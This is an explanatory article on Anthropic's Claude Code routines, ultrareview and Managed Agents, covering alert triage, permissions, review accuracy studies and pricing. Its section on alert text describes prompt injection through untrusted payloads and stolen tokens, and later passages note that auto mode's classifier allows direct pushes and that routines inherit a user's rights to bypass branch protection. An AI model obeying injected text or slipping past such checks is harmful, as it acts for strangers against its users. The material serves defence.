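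A program that exceeds the limit receives an error and the time when it can retry. GitHub events have hourly caps too, but the service drops any events above them, so some pull requests in a busy repository might never get their automatic review. The team could add a nightly schedule to the same routine and have Claude look for unreviewed pull requests.

### From an alert to a draft pull request

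Alert triage, the first investigation of a warning from a live system, shows how the parts work together. Anthropic listed it at launch as a common use among early customers but gave no figures on how often Claude's fixes were right.

Suppose that an online shop's checkout page starts to fail at night. The team has a routine with access to the shop's repository and its monitoring tool. The saved prompt tells Claude to investigate the alert it receives, find the cause, make the smallest fix and open a draft pull request. A run might go as follows:

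1. The number of errors passes a threshold. The monitoring tool sends the alert text and the token to the routine's address.
2. The server creates a session and returns a link to it.
3. The session copies the repository's default branch and runs the setup script.
4. Claude reads the prompt and the alert. Through a connector, it gets the stack trace, a list of the function calls that led to the error.
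5. Claude compares the trace with recent commits. One of them made discount codes optional, but the checkout function still expects a code every time.
6. Claude corrects the function, runs the tests and uploads the change to a new branch. It then opens a draft pull request with a link to the alert.
7. The engineer on call reads the diff and decides whether to merge it. The engineer can also open the session and question Claude about the fix.

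The monitoring tool can cause duplicate work if the server's reply gets lost and the tool sends the alert again. The server can't recognise a repeated request, so it starts a second session. The team could tell Claude to look for an existing pull request first, but two sessions that start within seconds of each other may both find none. Grouping repeated alerts in the monitoring tool is more reliable.

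### Why alert text arrives as untrusted data

An alert can contain text written by strangers. For example, an error message may repeat what a visitor typed into the shop's address form. Anyone who steals the routine's token can also send text to the routine.

The service therefore places the text in a block called `routine-fire-payload`, which is labeled as untrusted. Claude should ignore any instructions in the block, except where the saved prompt directs it to act on them. The service does the same with text that a user adds through "Run now" on the website.

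So the saved prompt has to mention the alert. If the prompt is only "Fix problems in the checkout page", Claude treats the alert as background information and may not investigate it. Anthropic suggests wording such as "Investigate the alert described in the routine-fire-payload block". A prompt that told Claude to follow any instructions in the block would remove most of the protection, because someone who stole the token could then give Claude orders.

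The label is an instruction to the model and not a technical barrier, so a well-written injection could still succeed.

Claude treats a routine's saved prompt as its assignment, but not as live approval for a particular action. In an ordinary session, a user can often lift a safety block by naming the exact action and allowing it, but approval written into the prompt in advance can't do this.

### Whose authority does a run have?

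Claude acts through the user's accounts, so its commits and pull requests appear under the user's GitHub name, and its Slack messages come from the user's Slack account. Colleagues may think the user wrote a message that Claude sent overnight, so the user can tell Claude to mark its messages as automated.

A new routine includes all the user's connectors by default, and Claude can use them to change data as well as read it. Someone who has connected email, a calendar and Slack would give the alert routine access to all three unless they removed the ones it didn't need. Restricting the environment's internet access doesn't block connectors, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

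#### Which branches can Claude change?

Claude uploads its work to a branch whose name starts with `claude/`, unless the prompt names another branch. Before the April launch, this was a restriction that applied unless the user switched it off for each repository. The current guide describes it as Claude's normal behaviour and includes instructions to control access with GitHub's own rules.

Those rules matter because Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model checks actions in place of a person, may not stop a direct push to the repository's default branch. Anthropic's page on permission modes lists such pushes among the actions the classifier normally allows. By default, the classifier blocks forced pushes, which can overwrite history, and merges of pull requests that no person has approved.

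A GitHub administrator can set stricter conditions for a branch, such as requiring signed commits or a successful trial deployment before a merge. However, GitHub applies these rules to a routine as if the user had made the change, so the routine can bypass any rule that the user can.

This often affects the people most likely to automate a repository. Administrators may have bypass rights, and since May 2026 repository owners have also been able to give them to individual users (GitHub, 2026). When someone bypasses a branch protection rule, Git shows which rules the push ignored, but GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git* (2023) explains that these messages don't block the push. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes a newer option that lets exempt roles, teams and apps skip the rules silently.

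A team that wants a person to review every change should therefore check whether the routine's owner has bypass rights. If so, the team can remove those rights or create the routine from an account without them.

Branch rules also can't stop a run from sending a Slack message or changing a bug list. Even an unmerged branch can cause harm if the repository automatically runs code from every new branch and gives that code access to secrets such as passwords. Auto mode addresses part of this risk by blocking commits that would make that code send secrets somewhere new.

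### What does "succeeded" mean?

The routine's page shows one of three results for each finished run:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | The session ended and Claude Code reported no failure |
| Failed | The session stopped unexpectedly or ended with an error, or someone archived it before the run started |
| Cancelled | The run didn't fail, but someone archived its session |

The run history can show success even when Claude didn't complete the task. For example, the checkout routine might try to download the stack trace directly from a website that its environment doesn't allow. The request fails, Claude explains that it couldn't investigate, and the session ends normally. The blocked request appears only in the transcript.

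A "cancelled" result can also be misleading, because archiving a successful run's session changes the result to "cancelled" without affecting the work.

Users can open the transcript of a run or ask Claude Code to explain what happened, for example with `/schedule why did my nightly review do nothing this morning?`. Claude then reads the run's log, including errors and denied permissions. For important work, the prompt could require a short message at the end of every run, even when there was nothing to do. If no message arrives, the team knows to check.

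### When a run can't continue

If the user's GitHub connection has expired when a run is due, the routine skips the run. It keeps skipping runs for up to 72 hours and resumes automatically if the user reconnects in that time. After 72 hours it turns off, and the user has to reconnect GitHub and turn it back on.

For example, if the connection expires at 6 p.m. on Friday, a nightly routine misses its runs over the weekend. A user who reconnects on Monday morning doesn't have to do anything else, but on Tuesday reconnecting alone would no longer be enough.

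Permission prompts can also hold up the work. Before the launch, Anthropic stated in its documentation that these tasks ran without them. A new run on Anthropic's servers now normally starts in auto mode, but some actions still need a person's approval, for example when the user or the organisation has set a rule that requires it. Claude Code also stops and asks if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total.

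The prompt then waits in the session until someone answers it. Unlike a Managed Agents session, which can wait indefinitely, a cloud session loses its virtual machine after a period of inactivity. According to Anthropic's guide to cloud sessions, this can happen while Claude is waiting for approval to use a connector. Reopening the session restores the conversation on a new machine, but any commands and subagents that were still running will have stopped.

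An alert at 3 a.m. could therefore lead to no pull request by morning, even though Claude began work immediately. Users can reduce the risk by testing the routine with "Run now" and watching for prompts. A later run may still stop if it needs an action that the test didn't.

### Scheduled deployments in Managed Agents

Developers who build their own agents have a similar feature, scheduled deployments. Anthropic added it on June 9, according to Kno2gether's *Run a Scheduled Claude Agent With Zero Infrastructure*. A deployment combines an agent, an environment, a first message and a cron schedule, and starts a new session at each scheduled time. The table compares deployments with routines, using details from Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*.

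| | Routine | Scheduled deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | A Claude Code subscriber | A developer using the API |
| What starts it | A schedule, an API request or a GitHub event | A schedule or a manual API request |
| Shortest interval | One hour | One minute |
| Time zone for cron | UTC unless the expression names another | Chosen by the developer |
| Accounts it uses | The user's own | Those whose credentials the developer attaches |
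| Spending | Counts towards the subscription's limits | The developer can set a limit for each run |

A deployment doesn't need a GitHub trigger, because the developer's application can receive the event and create a session itself. A deployment's schedule follows local clock changes, so a job set for 8 p.m. in New York stays at 8 p.m. all year. To spread the load, the service delays each run by up to 15% of the interval between runs, capped at nine minutes, so a job that runs every ten minutes can start up to 90 seconds late.

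The spending limit applies to each run separately. A nightly deployment with a limit of $20 could therefore cost about $600 over 30 days.

A deployment also keeps using the same version of its agent. If the developer improves the agent's instructions, the scheduled runs use the old ones until the developer updates the deployment too. This keeps the runs from changing unexpectedly, but they can repeat a mistake the developer has already fixed in the agent.

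The service records each attempt to start a session. A successful record means only that the session began, which is less than "succeeded" means for a routine. To find out how the work went, the developer has to follow the session's events. The developer can also define an outcome at the start of each run, so that a grader checks the result against a rubric.

If too many sessions are starting at once, the service records a failure and doesn't try again until the next scheduled time. A weekly compliance scan would be delayed a week unless someone starts the run by hand. Other problems, such as an archived environment, pause the deployment immediately. The service doesn't make up the missed runs after the developer fixes the problem and resumes the schedule.

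Some companies have replaced their own schedulers with this feature. Actively AI, which makes sales software, uses it to refresh answers about which customers to contact, according to Anthropic's announcement. Rakuten uses it for weekly and monthly reports.

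## How does ultrareview find bugs?

A routine can open a pull request, but someone has to decide whether to merge it. Ultrareview can look for bugs in the change before they decide. A user or a script has to request each review; Claude and routines don't start reviews automatically.

### A review from start to finish

Suppose that a developer at an online shop has just made discount codes optional and wants to check the change before merging it. According to Anthropic's guide to the command, the review goes as follows:

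1. The developer types `/code-review ultra`. The review covers everything that differs between the current branch and the repository's default branch, including changes the developer hasn't committed. To review a pull request instead, the developer adds its number.
2. Claude Code displays the scope and the estimated cost, then waits for confirmation. For a branch, the scope includes the number of files and lines.
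3. Claude Code uploads a copy of the repository to a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. For a pull request it uploads nothing, and the sandbox clones the code from GitHub through the account the developer has connected.
4. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel.
5. Ultrareview independently reproduces and verifies each bug that it will report.
6. The findings appear in the developer's Claude Code session, each with its location and an explanation. The developer can then ask Claude to fix them.

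In the shop's case, one agent might suspect that the checkout function crashes when the customer enters no discount code, and another that it crashes when the basket is empty. A verifier could try to reproduce both crashes. If the first one happens but an earlier check rejects empty baskets, the developer sees only the first finding.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many agents ultrareview uses, which models they use or how they reproduce a bug. Running the code gives stronger evidence than rereading it, but the guide doesn't state that every check involves running the code.

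A review typically takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the developer can keep working while it runs. If the developer stops it early, they get no partial results. For a pull request, the developer can have the findings posted as a single comment under their GitHub name. The comment doesn't count as an approval.

Scripts can use a separate command, `claude ultrareview`, which by default waits up to 45 minutes for the review to finish, according to Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview*. The command reports success whenever the review finishes, even if the review found bugs. To block faulty changes, a script therefore has to read the findings as well.

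### Size limits and excluded accounts

By default, ultrareview accepts changes of up to 500 files and 8,000 lines. Claude Code refuses larger changes, so the developer has to split them. If a change is within these limits but the repository is too big to upload, the developer can open a draft pull request on GitHub and review that. Ultrareview can't review pull requests on a company's own GitHub server, but the company's developers can review a local branch.

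Some users can't run ultrareview at all:

- people who have signed in to Claude Code only with an API key, until they sign in with a Claude account
- people who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry
- organisations that have zero data retention or Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys

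On the three outside platforms, and in organisations with zero data retention or the HIPAA settings, `/code-review ultra` runs an ordinary local review instead, so using the command there does not mean the code has had the deeper check.

### The local command and Code Review

Anthropic has two other review tools with similar names. The `/code-review` command without `ultra` gives quick feedback in the current session. Code Review, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, examines pull requests automatically.

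| | `/code-review` | Ultrareview | Code Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A user, Claude or a routine | A user or a script | A new pull request, a new upload or a comment |
| Where it runs | In the current Claude Code session | On Anthropic's servers | On Anthropic's servers |
| Typical duration | Seconds to a few minutes | 5 to 15 minutes | 20 minutes on average |
| Where the findings appear | In the session | In the session, or also in a pull request comment | Beside the relevant lines of the pull request |
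| Who can use it | Claude Code users | Users with a Claude account, apart from those listed above | Team and Enterprise customers |

The local command has an effort setting. At `low`, it reports only the highest-confidence findings. Higher settings cover more but can raise more false alarms.

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a process much like ultrareview's. Each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a verification step checks the possible bugs against how the code actually behaves. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them. It sorts them into bugs to fix before merging, minor points, and older bugs that the change didn't cause. It never approves or blocks a pull request, but a team can write its own script to block merges when the review finds a serious bug.

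#### Anthropic's results

Anthropic uses Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of them now receive substantive review comments, up from 16% before. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The number of findings depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Size of the pull request | Share with findings | Average number of issues |
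|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Small changes can be dangerous. In one case, Code Review flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

These figures don't measure ultrareview, for which Anthropic has published no error rates. They also measure Code Review only partially. The 54% is the share of pull requests that received comments, not a count of bugs. The 1% depends on engineers marking wrong findings, which some may ignore instead. Neither number shows how many bugs the agents missed.

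A code review tool can write useful comments and still miss most bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. They rated 78% of its comments as useful, but the tool found only 8% of the bugs.

### Why search and verification do different jobs

Searching in parallel reduces the number of missed bugs. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of finding a certain bug. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one finds it about 92% of the time.

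If the reviewers all notice and overlook the same things, however, the other four add nothing and the group still finds the bug only 40% of the time. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. For example, half the bugs might be easy, so that each reviewer finds them 70% of the time, and half might be hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 40%, but the group's result changes:

| How the reviewers' mistakes are related | Chance that at least one of the five finds a bug |
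|---|---|
| Independent | 92% |
| Some bugs are hard for everyone | 70% |
| Identical | 40% |

More reviewers also produce more false alarms. Suppose the search returns 20 candidates, of which 8 are real bugs. A developer would waste time on the other 12. A verifier that keeps 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms leaves, on average, 7.2 real bugs and 1.2 false alarms. This raises the share of real bugs in the list from 40% to about 86%.

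Verification can't recover bugs that the reviewers missed, and it wrongly rejects a few that they found. In this example, the share of bugs caught by the five independent reviewers falls from 92% to 83% after verification. The verifier also has to avoid repeating the reviewers' mistakes. If it accepted half of their false alarms, only 55% of the bugs on the final list would be real.

#### How independent are the agents?

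Studies suggest that language models' errors overlap a good deal. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten models judging other models' answers provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, because they made some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Ultrareview's agents are presumably all Claude models, so they probably gain less from working in parallel than independent reviewers would.

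A code review experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) supports the same conclusion. An orchestrating agent combined five separate reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol into one. The share of known bugs in the top five findings rose from about 57% to 62%, at more than five times the cost. Five fully independent reviews would together have found nearly all the known bugs. Shared mistakes may not be the only reason for the small gain, because the orchestrator may also have discarded correct findings when it merged the reviews.

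Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive list was cheaper and worked about as well. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points at a similar cost, while Claude Opus 5, which already reported more findings, gained almost nothing.

### What independent tests have found

None of these studies tested ultrareview, but several tested Claude or similar models on related tasks. Their results vary widely because the studies used different models and counted different things.

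Yang and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, ran the largest comparison. They collected 1,000 bugs from public projects. People had caught half of these bugs before merging and half afterwards. Each agent reviewed the change that introduced the bug without being told that it contained one. Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's command-line agent, included the bug in its top five findings 71.9% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, about five months earlier, was 47.7%.

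Opus 5 scored 79.6% on bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% on bugs they had missed. Agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reader couldn't see in the changed lines alone. On two of Microsoft's private repositories, performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

Other tests have given lower figures:

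- Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human reviewers' comments into automatic tests. Claude Code and three other tools together solved only about 40% of the tasks. A tool could fail by suggesting a different fix from the human reviewer's, so this isn't purely a measure of missed bugs.
- The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the known bugs. These systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2.

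A clean review is therefore only partly reassuring. Suppose 30% of a team's changes contain one serious bug, and a review catches 72% of those bugs without raising false alarms. About 11% of the changes with a clean review would still contain a serious bug.

#### Convincing but wrong code

Wrong code is harder to catch when it already passes the project's tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers in Claude Code, using 90 changes that had passed such tests and were written by other agents. Based on stricter tests and a later check, 55 of the changes were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewer could run the code and write its own tests.

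| Claude Opus 5.5's effort setting | Wrong changes it accepted | Correct changes it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 6% |
| Medium | 47% | 6% |
| High | 45% | 6% |

More effort helped at first, but raising it from medium to high caught only one more wrong change. The smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, also accepted about half the wrong changes at high effort.

These error rates may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have asked for the behaviour that the strict test required, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Two of the three authors also work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software has an AI model review each upload.

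#### Why do agents miss bugs?

The agents that Yang and colleagues studied opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in 8% of their turns.

Some agents also relied on the author's claims about the change. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the author had written, in both a comment and the pull request's description, that the code did what they intended. Running several agents doesn't help catch such an error if they all rely on the same comment.

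Ultrareview's reproduction step could help with part of this, because a crash is hard to explain away. But the step applies only to bugs that an agent already suspects, so it can't help if no agent questions the misleading comment.

#### What about people?

People and agents miss different problems. In Yang and colleagues' test, human reviewers had caught about half the bugs and Opus 5 caught 71.9%. Together they caught 82.1%. People were better at spotting hard-to-maintain code, and agents at finding severe bugs.

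Automatic reviews don't always save time. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 industrial study by Cihan and colleagues that covered 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automatic comments but reported that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

There are few detailed accounts from ultrareview users. The replies to *Claude Code /ultrareview*, a launch post by rohanrecommends on Product Hunt, are mostly questions about cost, duplicate findings and links between files. One commenter, who was already using a second agent and sometimes a third to check the first one's findings, asked whether ultrareview catches what the third catches. Nobody in the discussion had measured this.

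### Can Claude review code that Claude wrote?

Many ultrareview users will have written the change with Claude Code, so a Claude model may be reviewing its own work or another Claude model's. The reviewer might then be too lenient, or it might misunderstand the code in the same way the writer did.

A model's leniency toward its own work seems to depend mainly on whether it judges that work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the same actions in different settings. The models judged their own work more favourably in the conversation where they had produced it. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code had little effect.

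Ultrareview should largely avoid this problem because it examines the repository in a separate cloud session. The local command also works in its own context window. A developer who asks Claude "Is this right?" at the end of a coding session doesn't have that protection.

Claude may also prefer code that looks like its own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over those of the Chinese model DeepSeek 75% of the time, while two other models chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The difference was no longer significant once all the code had the same style. Haiku's preference seems to have come more from its code being well documented than from having written it.

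A fresh conversation doesn't remove the blind spots a reviewer shares with the model that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
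| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed three of its own ten wrong solutions but broke three correct ones. GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse overall, so a different model is not necessarily a better reviewer, especially if it is weaker at the task. Ultrareview might do better than Claude did here because it verifies its findings and normally leaves the code unchanged until the user asks for a fix.

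Combining two models can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the combination. Song worked alone and excluded some records of uncertain origin, so the result needs repeating.

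For an important change, a team can add checks that don't depend on Claude's reading of the code. A person who knows what the change is for can write tests before Claude starts work, and a strong model from another developer can review the result. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies also share errors, so this review won't be fully independent.

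## Do the three products share one system, and what does each cost?

Routines and ultrareview both run as Claude Code cloud sessions. Managed Agents is a separate API with its own keys, billing and data rules. It charges for tokens and running time, while routines count against a subscription's allowance and each ultrareview costs about $5 to $25 after a few free ones.

### Is there one execution layer?

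People often describe the three products as three ways to access one execution layer. This could mean that developers control all three the same way, that Anthropic built them to the same design, or that they run on the same servers.

#### Separate interfaces

Anthropic describes each run of a routine as a full Claude Code cloud session and uses the same term for an ultrareview. Both need a Claude account, so a developer who has only an API key can't use either. An organisation that turns off cloud sessions also loses its routines.

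Managed Agents needs an API key from the Claude Console. A program can also start a routine through an API request, but Anthropic states that the `/fire` address for these requests is only for users with Claude accounts and is "not part of the Claude Platform API surface". It has its own beta label, `experimental-cc-routine-2026-04-01`.

| | Managed Agents | Routines | Ultrareview |
|---|---|---|---|
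| How a user signs in | API key | Claude account | Claude account |
| What starts a run | A request from the developer's application, or a schedule | A schedule, an API request or a GitHub event | A command from a user or a script |
| What Anthropic charges for | Tokens, plus $0.08 per hour of running time | Use of the subscription, then usage credits if the user has turned them on | Usage credits, after three free runs on some plans |
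| Who can call it | Any API account | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise subscribers, and programs that have the routine's token | Claude account holders, except in the excluded organisations |

The data rules differ as well. Anthropic doesn't cover hosted Managed Agents under zero data retention or a HIPAA agreement, and organisations with either arrangement can't run ultrareview.

Managed Agents and Claude Code share some vocabulary. Both have "sessions" and "environments", and both offer "limited" network access with an option to allow package managers. Claude Code uses limited access by default, while the Managed Agents API defaults to almost unrestricted access.

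#### A related design

Anthropic designed Managed Agents to accommodate different harnesses, including Claude Code. Claude Code could therefore run on the service, but this doesn't show that routines or ultrareview do.

The products also share a history, because the Agent SDK that came before Managed Agents uses Claude Code's harness. But Anthropic doesn't state that Managed Agents uses it too.

#### Possibly the same servers

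The best evidence for shared infrastructure comes from Angela Jiang and Katelyn Lesse, whom Shipper introduced on the podcast *AI & I* in May as the Claude platform's heads of product and engineering. In a July interview with Sequoia Capital, *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Lesse said their team runs both the public APIs and the internal infrastructure for Anthropic's products, "the layer that our apps build on top of internally".

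Lesse didn't mention routines or ultrareview there. Lesse also described Managed Agents as offering the same infrastructure that Anthropic kept setting up for its own products. That could mean one shared system or several systems built the same way.

*Code with Claude*, a listener's notes on the May podcast, is more specific. The host worried that developers outside Anthropic would fall behind Claude Code's new features. According to the notes, Lesse replied that Claude Code and Anthropic's other products are built on the same platform, so the differences should shrink over time. The notes aren't a transcript, and "platform" could mean just the basic API that every Claude product uses to reach the model. The reply also implies that differences still existed in May.

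The sandboxes may be different. Managed Agents gives each session a container, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a virtual machine. This isn't conclusive, because containers can run inside virtual machines.

The evidence suggests that the three products have related designs and share some infrastructure, but not that they have a common interface. It isn't known whether they all use the same servers. Customers should check each product separately, because a security review of Managed Agents doesn't cover routines, and a developer can't assume that a setting in one product exists in another.

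### What Managed Agents charges for

A Managed Agents bill has two main parts, tokens and running time. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the running-time fee as $0.08 per hour, with time measured to the millisecond. The fee includes the container and applies only while the session's status is `running`, not while the session is waiting for a message or an approval, rescheduling, or terminated.

Token prices depend on the model. Output costs five times as much as input:

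| Price per million tokens | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 |

The last two columns are for prompt caching, which lets the service reuse the part of the history it has already processed. Storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs much less. Each read renews the five minutes. Managed Agents uses caching automatically.

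A few other charges and rules affect the total:

- Each web search costs 1 cent, in addition to the tokens in its results. Fetching a page costs only the tokens.
- Keeping the model's processing in the United States adds 10% to token prices.
- Fast mode, which can produce output up to 2.5 times as fast, doubles token prices on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.
- The 50% discount for batch processing doesn't apply. A job that could wait until morning might therefore have cheaper tokens on the Messages API, but the developer would have to build the agent.

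### Bill 1: a 90-minute build repair

In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, or about $0.43 if most of the input comes from the cache. But 50,000 input tokens is very little for an agent that works for an hour, because the history counts as input again each time the agent calls the model.

Suppose instead that the build agent runs for 90 minutes and makes 60 requests to Opus 5.5. These numbers are invented for illustration:

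- The first request contains 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and other material.
- Each step adds 1,500 tokens to the history, of which Claude writes 500 and a tool returns 1,000.

The first request has 10,000 input tokens, the second 11,500 and the last 98,500. Together they have 60 × 10,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 59) = 3,255,000 input tokens. Only 98,500 of these are new, and the service can read the rest from the cache.

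| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | 98,500 × $5 / 1,000,000 | $0.49 |
| Repeated input, read from the cache | 3,156,500 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 | $0.63 |
| Output | 30,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 | $0.60 |
| Running time | 1.5 hours × $0.08 | $0.12 |
| Waiting overnight for a reply | Free | $0.00 |
| Total | | $1.84 |

Tokens make up 93% of this bill. Without caching, the same session would cost $13.74, and the charge for running time would be less than 1% of that total.

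The hourly fee matters more with a cheaper model. If every model needed the same number of tokens, the repair would cost:

| Model | Tokens | Running time | Total | Running time as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $2.82 | $0.12 | $2.94 | 4% |
| Opus 5.5 | $1.72 | $0.12 | $1.84 | 7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.86 | $0.12 | $0.98 | 12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.18 | 67% |

A weaker model may need more attempts. Haiku also becomes five times as expensive for any request with a prompt of more than 100,000 tokens, though the repair's prompts stay just under that. On a larger model, the running-time fee can still exceed the token cost if the agent spends most of its time waiting for a slow command. An hour of running time costs the same as 4,000 output tokens on Opus 5.5.

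#### The hidden cost of a pause

Waiting is free, but resuming can cost more than the running time did. By the next morning, the cached history has expired, so when the developer sends a new message, the service has to process about 100,000 tokens again. That costs about $0.50 if it writes them to the five-minute cache, compared with $0.02 to read them from a cache that was still active.

A build that takes longer than five minutes could have the same effect during a session, unless the service uses the one-hour cache, which costs more to write. Developers can't avoid every pause, but they can start a new session for each unrelated task instead of continuing one with a long history.

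#### Prices since April

The running-time fee is the same as in Anthropic's launch announcement, but tokens are now cheaper. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.7, the new Opus model in April, at $5 for input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cache reads. At those prices the build repair would cost $3.06, so Opus 5.5 is about 40% cheaper for the same number of tokens. Most of the saving comes from cache reads.

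### Bill 2: a nightly routine

A routine has no price of its own and no hourly fee, because it draws on the owner's subscription.

Suppose a routine checks the day's code changes every night with 20 requests to Opus 5.5, and its history grows at the same rate as in the build repair. Each run would use about $0.48 of tokens at API prices, or $14.45 over 30 nights, but a subscriber who stays within the plan's limits pays nothing extra. The same job run as a scheduled deployment in Managed Agents, with 30 minutes of running time each night, would cost $15.65 over the 30 nights.

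Heavy users can get tokens worth much more than their subscription costs. Forkast quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of Claude Fable 5 tokens in one unusually busy day on a plan that cost $100 a month.

A subscriber's bill can depend on the model. Anthropic includes Fable in the Max and Ultra plans for up to half of the weekly limit, but Pro subscribers must buy usage credits separately to use it. If those credits cost the same as API tokens, running the nightly routine on Fable 5.2 would cost a Pro subscriber about $26 a month. That would be more than the Pro plan itself, which cost $20 a month in June according to Superblocks' *Claude Code Pricing 2026* (2026).

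### Bill 3: a weekly ultrareview

Ultrareview doesn't use the subscription's ordinary allowance. Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers get three free runs per account, which don't renew. After that, each review is charged to usage credits and typically costs $5 to $25, depending on the size of the change. In June, the range was $5 to $20, according to allthings.how, and Team and Enterprise customers had no free runs.

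A developer who runs one review a week would pay:

| Period | Free reviews | Paid reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 3 | 1 | $5–25 |
| Each later four weeks | 0 | 4 | $20–100 |
| First year | 3 | 49 | $245–1,225 |

A $15 review costs about as much as eight of the build repairs above, so a team may want to save it for substantial changes. The local `/code-review` command counts towards normal usage.

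A free run counts as used once the cloud session starts, even if the developer stops the review or it fails. If a paid review stops early, the developer pays only for the part that ran. If a script stops waiting before the findings arrive, the review may continue on Anthropic's servers. Running the command again starts a second review and adds a second charge.

### Budgets and usage limits

#### Managed Agents

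A session's spending limit caps what a single runaway task can cost. For the build repair, a $5 limit would be plenty for a difficult bug but would stop an agent that was making no progress.

A session limit doesn't control how many sessions a program creates. *Pricing & Limits*, an unofficial guide from May, lists a maximum of 60 creation requests per minute for each organisation. If a faulty program created 60 build repairs a minute and all ran to completion, it would add about $110 to the bill every minute. The guide also mentions spending limits for the whole organisation, which are a better defence against such a mistake.

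Anthropic wants agents to manage their budgets, not just stop when the money runs out. In the July interview, Lesse described a future in which a developer gives an agent only an outcome and a budget, and the agent decides how to spend it. According to the *Code with Claude* notes, Jiang expected in May that giving an agent only an outcome might be possible within a year, but that budgets would still be somewhat inaccurate.

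#### Subscriptions

Anthropic defines its individual plans' limits as multiples of Pro's, not as numbers of tokens:

| Plan | Limit every five hours | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1× | 1× |
| Max | 5× | 5× |
| Ultra | None for verified accounts | 10× |

Users therefore can't calculate in advance how much of their allowance a nightly routine will need, but they can run it once and compare their usage page before and after. A run at 2 a.m. is unlikely to run into the five-hour limit, but it leaves less of the weekly limit for the user's own work.

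When a subscriber reaches a limit, the service rejects further routine runs until the limit resets, unless usage credits are on. With credits on, routines keep running and the subscriber pays for the extra use. Paid ultrareviews also require credits, so a developer who turns them on for a weekly review may unexpectedly pay for routine runs that the service would otherwise have rejected.

As a further safeguard, users must confirm the cost before an interactive ultrareview starts. The script version skips this step, and running the command counts as consent. A team that used the script to review ten pull requests a day, at $15 each, would spend $150 a day.

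Subscriptions and the API are also becoming less separate. Anthropic now gives Max subscribers $100 of API credits a month, Ultra subscribers $200 and Team customers up to $500. If these credits cover Managed Agents, a Max subscriber could run about 54 of the build repairs each month without paying more.

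## How reliable is work that nobody supervises?

A routine that runs at 2 a.m. can go wrong if Claude writes a bad fix, if it does something the user never asked for, or if part of the service is unavailable when the run is due. Each problem needs separate evidence. For example, the check that stops Claude from deleting a database doesn't test whether its code works.

### Does the agent do the task correctly?

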